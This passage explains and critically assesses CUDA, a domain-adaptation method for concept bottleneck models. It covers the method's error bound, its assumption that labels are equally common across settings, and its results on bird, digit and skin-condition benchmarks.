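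Xu and colleagues' own method, CUDA, trains on labelled images from the old setting and unlabelled images from the new one. One network learns to predict an image's setting from its concept vector, while the concept predictor learns to make that prediction difficult. If the concept predictor succeeded completely, it would predict each concept equally often in both settings, even if 19% of the birds are brown in one and 17% in the other. Xu and colleagues therefore stop rewarding it for raising the other network's loss once that loss reaches a chosen threshold.

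They justify this with a bound on the error in the new setting:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}\le\epsilon_{\text{old}}+\tfrac12 d+\eta+R\,\mathbb E\lVert\hat c-c\rVert.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ is the error in the old setting with true concepts, $d$ measures how much the concept vectors differ between settings, and $\eta$ is the lowest combined error that a single label predictor can have across both. The last term is a constant times the concept error in the old setting. CUDA's training reduces every term except $\eta$, which can't be measured without the missing labels. If the method made landbirds in the new setting look like waterbirds in the old one, $d$ could be small while $\eta$ was large.

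Part of the theory behind CUDA also assumes that each label is equally common in both settings. Someone using CUDA at a new hospital would need reason to believe that the disease is about as common there as in the training data.

| Task | CBM without adaptation | Best standard adaptation method | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two classes | 74.8% | 56.0% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, 200 species | 63.9% | 79.9% | 75.9% |
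| Plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds | 49.7% | 66.0% | 95.2% |
| Skin conditions, lighter to medium skin | 72.4% | 76.3% | 78.9% |

The standard adaptation methods had no concept labels. With only two bird classes, concept labels add a great deal of information about each bird, and CUDA did far better than the standard methods. When the task labels named the species, the best standard method beat CUDA by 4 points.

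The two-class result is weak evidence that naming the errors made the repair possible. CUDA's label accuracy was 18 points higher than the CBM's, but its concept accuracy was only 1 point higher (94.6% against 93.6%). Like a CEM, CUDA passes vectors to the label predictor, so most of the improvement may have come from information in the vectors that the concept scores don't capture. On the digits, concept accuracy did improve, from 86.3% to 98.5%.
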